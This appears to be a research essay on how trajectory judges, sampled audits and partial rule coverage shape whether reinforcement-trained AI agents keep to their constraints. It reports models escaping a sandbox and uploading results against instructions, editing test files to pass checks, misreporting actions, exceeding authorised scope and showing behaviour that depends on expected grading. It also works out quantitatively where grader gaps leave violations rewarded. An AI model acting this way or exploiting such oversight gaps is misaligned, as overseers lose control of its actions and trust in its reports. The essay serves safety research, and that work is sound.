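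Showing a judge only the relevant part of a trajectory can improve accuracy as well as reduce cost. When Wan and colleagues added other screenshots from the same trajectory to the one that decided the verdict, the judge's combined score fell from 68 to 61, and it wrongly accepted more failed attempts. A program could look for risky actions, such as changes to permissions, and give the judge those steps with the surrounding context. But the judge would miss any violation that the program didn't recognise as risky.

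### Judging a random sample

Random sampling works well for measurement. In simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), labelling a random 12% of episodes was enough to estimate an agent's quality with an average error of about 0.02. In training, however, every attempt the judge doesn't check keeps its full reward, even if it broke the rules.

Suppose the developer judges a random fraction $q$ of trajectories and the agent can't tell which. A violation then costs $q\lambda r$ on average, and a compliant attempt loses $q\lambda f$ to false alarms. The earlier condition for compliance to pay becomes

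$$q\lambda(r - f) > g$$

With 80% recall, a 3% false-positive rate and a gain of 1 from breaking the rule, the penalty λ has to exceed 1.30 when the judge reads everything. At $q = 0.1$, the bill falls from $240,000 to $24,000, but λ has to exceed 13.0, which is ten times larger. If no judge checks a rule, $q$ is zero and no penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it.

This condition, like the earlier one, suits algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five recent training runs of this kind, including one on constraints.

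Even with such an algorithm, large and rare penalties make training noisy. Out of 100 violating attempts, a judge that reads everything penalizes about 80, give or take 4. A judge that reads a tenth penalizes about 8, give or take 3, so the total penalty varies much more from batch to batch. False alarms are rarer but more damaging. A group of eight attempts that all comply and succeed should produce no update. If the judge wrongly reports one of them, a penalty of 13 produces a very large update, giving that attempt an advantage of −11.4 and each of the others +1.6.

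### How clipping and normalisation cancel the penalty

Some training systems clip rewards to a fixed range to prevent such extreme updates. Suppose no reward can fall below −1. A violator that succeeds but gets caught should score 1 − 13 = −12, but clipping raises this to −1, so it loses only 2 points. At $q = 0.1$ and 80% recall, its average penalty is 0.16 points, far less than the 1 point it gained by breaking the rule.

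Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect. One extreme penalty also raises the standard deviation, so in a group of eight no advantage can fall below −2.65. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. In the earlier example, where one of eight attempts at the impossible task is a violation, a judge with 80% recall that reads a tenth of attempts catches the violator 8% of the time, so the violator's average advantage is +2.22 for any λ above 1. The judge would have to read more than 62.5% of attempts to make this average negative.

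Li, Wang and colleagues also tested sampling during training. Their models had learned to cheat an easy-to-run check on programming problems and arithmetic puzzles, and the researchers used a more reliable check to audit some of the answers that passed. On the puzzles, they audited 28% of those answers at random and increased the penalty to compensate. By the end of training, fewer than 1% of attempts involved cheating in every run that did not divide by the standard deviation, compared with 19% in the one run that did.

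Even when the penalty worked, models trained with enlarged penalties scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower on new puzzles than models trained with a less random way of choosing audits. Auditing every passing answer gave scores within about two points of the less random method's, so noise from the random sampling probably caused most of the loss.

The better method audits whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest attempts passed, because cheating gains the largest advantage there, as it does for the lone violator in the eight-attempt example. On the programming problems, this method audited about a third of passing answers and nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Random audits of individual answers with the same penalty and budget rule left cheating at 46% to 56%, close to the 53% without audits. The better method also worked with a budget of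 20%, but not with 10%.

The same approach could direct a compliance judge towards nearly impossible tasks, where few attempts succeed and those that do are more likely to have broken a rule. The evidence comes from 40 training steps on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. It also relies on a check that Li, Wang and colleagues treat as reliable, so a fallible judge might do worse. The method audits only attempts that pass the initial check, so it would miss the agent that attacked an internal server and failed its spreadsheet task. To catch such cases, the developer would have to judge some failed attempts too.

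## Whether partial coverage leaves the credit problem in place

Judging only some attempts saves money, but other gaps would remain on an unlimited budget, because nobody has written the relevant rule or the log doesn't record the relevant act. Coverage is the share of constraints, tasks and steps that some grader checks. If it is incomplete, a short argument suggests that the original problem survives:

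1. Some violations help an agent complete tasks.
2. No grader checks some of these violations.
3. Training reinforces what the agent did in attempts that scored better than others at the same task.
4. Training therefore still reinforces some unchecked violations.

The administrator takeover in the social media task is an example of the first premise, and the third premise describes how GRPO works. The conclusion follows only if the agent also tries the unchecked violation at least once and succeeds more often that way than by complying.

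The second premise may continue to hold even if developers add a rubric item whenever a gap comes to light, because more capable agents can break rules that nobody had needed to check before. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had shown unwanted behaviour that "our existing deployment evaluations had not captured" (quoted by thezvi). The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then uploaded its benchmark results to GitHub against instructions. Earlier models had found no such weakness and had given up on the upload, so a rubric with no item about sandbox escapes would have seemed complete for them.

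OpenAI built new evaluations from the incident and trained the model to remember instructions better. thezvi objects that fixes like these address one failure at a time and leave the model's tendency to work around restrictions intact.

### Random gaps and systematic gaps

Two judges with the same coverage can have very different effects. Suppose one judge reads a random 90% of attempts and never makes a mistake. Every violation then has a 90% chance of a penalty, so λ must exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to outweigh a gain of 1. Another judge reads every attempt, but its rubric covers only nine of the ten rules. Any λ above 1 deters violations of those nine. The judge's recall for the tenth rule is zero, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it, however large λ is.

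A larger penalty can therefore make up for a random gap on average, although large, rare penalties cause noise and clipping problems. It can't make up for a systematic gap and may even do harm, because the larger penalty also applies to the judge's false alarms, which fall on compliant attempts as well as on those that break the tenth rule.

Coverage can also systematically miss whole types of task. If the judge runs on coding tasks but not on browser tasks, an agent can learn to respect its permissions in a terminal and ignore them on a website. It can also learn to ignore them in steps that the log doesn't record, such as those taken by a second agent that it starts.

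A broad rubric item can turn some systematic gaps into partial ones. An item such as "the agent did nothing that the developer would clearly have forbidden" might catch 30% of the violations that no specific item covers. With a 3% false-positive rate, λ would have to exceed 1/0.27, or about 3.7. That penalty is large, but it works on average with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But a vague item also penalises legitimate shortcuts, so a developer might reserve it for acts that are serious and hard to excuse.

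### How penalising one violation can promote another

Suppose an agent can't complete a task within the rules. At the start of training, it uses violation A in 20% of attempts and violation B in 5%, and both always succeed. In the other 75%, it complies and fails. With no judge, both violations earn 1 and compliance earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Relative to that mean, each violation has an advantage of +0.75 and compliance has −0.25.

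The developer then adds a judge that checks for A but not B, with λ = 1.5. A now earns −0.5, and the mean reward falls to 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.05. The advantage of A drops to −0.45 and that of compliance rises to +0.05, as the developer intended. But B's advantage also rises, from +0.75 to +1.05, even though its reward is unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the increase larger, from +1.73 to +3.36.

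Compliance loses its small positive advantage as A disappears, because A's low scores stop pulling the mean down and B's successes push it above zero. The table continues the example with a simplified training rule. Each unit of training multiplies the probability of a behaviour by $e^R$, where $R$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Units of training | A, with the judge | B, with the judge | Compliance, with the judge | Compliance, with no judge |
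|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 13.5% | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 90.6% | 9.2% | 2.0% |

A developer who tracked only A would see it fall from 20% to 0.2% and might conclude that the judge had worked. By then the agent would be breaking the rules in 91% of attempts. The judge slowed the decline in compliance but didn't change the agent's final behavior. The share of all violations that the judge caught fell from 80% at the start to about 0.2% at the end.

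This outcome depends on the agent discovering B. If B occurs in 5% of attempts, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain at least one B. If B never occurred, the agent would stop doing A and comply instead. Partial coverage may therefore be enough when the agent is very unlikely to try the unchecked violations.

The reward for compliance also matters. If compliant attempts earned 0.5 for stopping safely, B would gain on them half as fast but would still win.

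### A parallel in the economics of pay

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a worker's job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect their curiosity and creative thinking because the test doesn't measure them.

In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, the employer can measure only the first, and the worker doesn't mind risk. The best bonus for each unit of measured effort is then

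$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of additional effort on the second task rises. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus is smaller than $B_1$, possibly zero. If effort on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is larger than $B_1$.

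When an agent is trained, task completion is measured but obedience to unchecked rules is not. The model suggests that a developer with poor coverage should weaken the reward for completion where it conflicts with those rules. The simplest way is to remove tasks that the agent can complete only by breaking one of them. Holmström and Milgrom also found that an employer who can't measure performance well may do better to restrict what the worker is allowed to do. The equivalent for an agent is a sandbox with fewer permissions, which prevents B instead of penalising it.

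The comparison is loose because a worker responds to a contract deliberately, whereas training can make B more common even if the agent doesn't know how its reward works. But it is still useful to ask what sign $C_{12}$ would have for rules. In the table above, A and B are pure substitutes, so discouraging one makes the other more likely. They could instead be complements, if learning to obey one rule makes the agent more likely to obey the rest.

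### Whether good conduct spreads to unchecked rules

A language model doesn't learn each behaviour separately. Training it not to seize administrator rights might also make it less willing to use someone else's password, even if no judge had penalised it for doing that. If this effect were strong enough, a judge that covered a modest set of rules could make the model more likely to obey many others, and the fourth step of the argument would fail in practice.

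OpenAI published good evidence of such an effect in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about risks and corrigibility (openness to correction). A language model wrote realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in 12 domains, from health to engineering. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. The rubric favours the least risky workable plan, with clear conditions for aborting it and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

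These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models on 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the 53, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although none of the trait training had targeted tool use.

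A second experiment restricted the trait data to health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the baseline's 0.136. This result matters for the coverage argument because health conversations have little in common with impossible coding tasks.

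The gains came from the rewards, not just the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model improved significantly on none of ten representative evaluations, whereas it improved on seven with the trait rewards.

Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the baseline refused 13.2% and 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain most of the improvement.

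The model may also have become better at detecting tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The smaller gain could have a cause unrelated to test detection, such as less room for improvement in ordinary conversations. But part of the larger gain could also appear only when the model detects signs of a test.

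Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding good behaviour in one place can improve behaviour elsewhere. For constraints on agents, the main limitation is that it's unclear how much the trait rewards had to compete with rewards for breaking rules. The argument about partial coverage concerns violations that keep earning reward throughout training. Some of the standard data may have contained tasks that rewarded such violations, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many or how often the model exploited them. We therefore don't know whether the improvement would last if breaking a particular unchecked rule earned reward thousands of times.

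The traits were also much broader than most compliance rules. Truthfulness plausibly covers deceptive tool use, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their training and evaluations may share such underlying tendencies. Training on an item such as "the agent uses only the rights of its site account" teaches an agent less about other situations. A developer who wants compliance to carry over to new situations should probably also include some items about general principles, such as asking before exceeding a permission.

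Anthropic's results were less encouraging. *Teaching Claude why* reports that nearly all the alignment training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat data without tool use, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but not for agents. When Anthropic repeated a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned behaviour in an agent test fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. Good conduct learned in conversation evidently doesn't always carry over to agents, and the two companies' results may differ because they trained on different data. Jagadeesh and colleagues note Anthropic's finding that documents explaining why a behaviour is right improved conduct in new situations more than demonstrations alone did.

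Bad conduct can spread as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and others taught models ways to cheat and then trained them on tasks that allowed cheating. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. If an agent earns more reward by breaking a rule that no judge checks, it could therefore become less inclined to obey the rules that a judge does check. With partial coverage, the spread of good conduct and the spread of bad conduct work against each other, and neither experiment measures which is stronger.

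### When good conduct depends on the grader

Good behaviour on unchecked rules is also worth less if the agent behaves well only because it expects a grader to check. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as graders reward the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes graders reward.

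Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes the grader wants, then observe what the model does. They fine-tune it on thousands of invented news articles, memos, papers and other documents that treat a claim about the grader's preferences as true. The documents describe only what graders and other parties prefer, never how AI models respond, so they give the model no example to imitate. Stating the claim in a prompt would be unreliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

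A single belief is not enough. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tune two copies of the model. One learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that another party $D$, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the feature:

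$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because it had learned only weakly to favour users.

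They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless coding-style choices, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

One of their tests resembles a constraint on an agent. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

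| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before anyone changed its beliefs, the late snapshot had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept the promise, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. A second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator showed the same pattern.

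A model like this would obey the rules it believed graders checked. If a judge penalised A, the model might learn that graders check conduct in general and stop using B as well. But if it still tried B occasionally, each unpenalised success would be evidence that graders don't check B. Random gaps in coverage give a model much less to learn from, because a violation that goes unpenalised once may be penalised the next time.

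Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests without any check on how they did it. Both had learned to edit the test files, an unchecked violation that earns reward. The average gap in the grader's favour on one matter of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Besides reinforcing a particular violation, partial coverage may therefore make the model's good behaviour elsewhere depend more on the presence of a grader.

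The evidence for the rise during training is limited to one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI's released models also get safety training. The o3 experiment didn't include a trajectory judge, so it can't show how one would have affected the gap. The documents about the grader may also have been more persuasive than those about OpenAI's leadership, which could inflate any single measurement of the gap. That would not explain why the gap grew between the early and late snapshots, so the growth is better evidence than the 87% and 9% alone.

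The two studies are compatible, because training that rewards good conduct may improve behaviour broadly and part of that improvement may still depend on the model expecting to be graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model could score well on alignment evaluations because it expects to be graded. Applying their method to the trait-trained model and its baseline would show how much of the gain depends on beliefs about grading.

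### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Violations of scope can persist even when a company trains and tests its models for conduct. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), an article in Business Standard, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported its actions and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

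Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This pattern would follow from the coverage argument if training rewarded persistence more reliably than it penalised overreach. The trade-off Jain described also makes it difficult to set rewards for safe stops.

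But we can't tell from this case whether trajectory judges work. OpenAI has not said which of them it used on GPT-6.1 Astra, which rules they covered or how heavily their scores counted. It didn't announce the expansion of such graders until August, so much of the model's training may have happened without the newer ones. The same test results could have come from a judge that checked scope but missed half the violations, a penalty that was too small, a set of training tasks that no judge covered, or a change unrelated to grading. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

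There is also no comparison model trained without conduct graders. GPT-6.1 Astra may have exceeded its scope more often than its predecessor but less often than it would have without the graders. Its greater ability also complicates the comparison with its predecessor, because a model that can find more ways past an obstacle has more chances to break a rule. The September incident in which a model in training reached the live internet doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI said a different model was responsible, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

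OpenAI's evaluations detected the overreach before release, so whatever graders it used in training had not removed a kind of violation that the company was already measuring. Those graders are unlikely to have done better at removing violations that nobody was measuring.

### An experiment with held-out rules

Researchers could measure how far compliance spreads by judging only some rules during training. They would start with perhaps a dozen rules, such as using only one account, writing only in one folder, not contacting outside servers and stopping when told to. For each rule, they would build tasks in which breaking it makes success more likely. They would divide the rules at random into two sets and train copies of the same model in five ways.

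| Training | Rules the judge checks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | None | Shows how often the agent breaks each rule without a judge |
| Partial judge 1 | Set 1 | Shows what happens to set 2 |
| Partial judge 2 | Set 2 | Shows what happens to set 1, in case one set is easier to obey |
| Full judge | Both sets | Shows how far direct penalties reduce each violation |
| Irrelevant judge | None, because it scores writing style | Shows whether any additional grading has the same effect |

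The researchers could count violations independently of the training judge by building tasks in which a program detects each violation from records the agent can't edit.

Let $U_0$ be how often the agent breaks a held-out rule after training on the outcome alone, $U_1$ how often after training with a judge that checks only the other rules, and $U_2$ how often after training with a judge that checks every rule. The share of the full judge's benefit that reaches an unchecked rule is

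$$T = \frac{U_0 - U_1}{U_0 - U_2}$$

Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 40% of attempts without a judge and in 4% with the full judge. If it breaks the rule in 13% of attempts with the partial judge, $T$ is 0.75 and compliance has mostly spread to this rule. At 30%, $T$ is 0.28. At 52%, $T$ is −0.33, which would mean that penalising violations of the other rules had pushed the agent towards breaking this one.

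There should be two kinds of task. In some, the agent could succeed by breaking either a judged rule or a held-out one, as in the example with A and B, so displacement could occur. In others, only breaking the held-out rule would work, so any change would reflect a more general lesson about rules. The researchers should also record how similar each held-out rule is to the judged ones, because compliance might spread easily from one permission to another but not from permissions to stop instructions.

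The result could depend on how long training lasts. Early on, the agent might obey every rule because it has learned to be generally careful. If the held-out violation still succeeds occasionally, reward could gradually undo that carefulness. The researchers would therefore have to measure violations throughout training and continue until the rates settled. They should also confirm that the agent tried the held-out violations during training, since reward can't reinforce a violation that never occurs.

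Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 30% would take about 350 test attempts per model. Differences between training runs are a bigger obstacle, because a model can discover different violations in two runs with identical settings. Five runs for each of the five kinds of training would make 25 in all, which is feasible with small open models but not with frontier ones. Small models might also generalise less than large ones, so a low $T$ in small models would not show that $T$ is low for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

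The method of Højmark and colleagues would then show why the agent obeyed the held-out rules. The researchers could teach one copy of the agent that graders check those rules and another that they don't. If the second copy began to break the rules, its earlier compliance had depended on expecting a grader. Varying only beliefs about grading could miss related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might care about being deployed, regardless of reward. Such a model could ignore what graders check but behave well wherever it thought its deployment was at stake, so the researchers would also need to vary its beliefs about what affects deployment.
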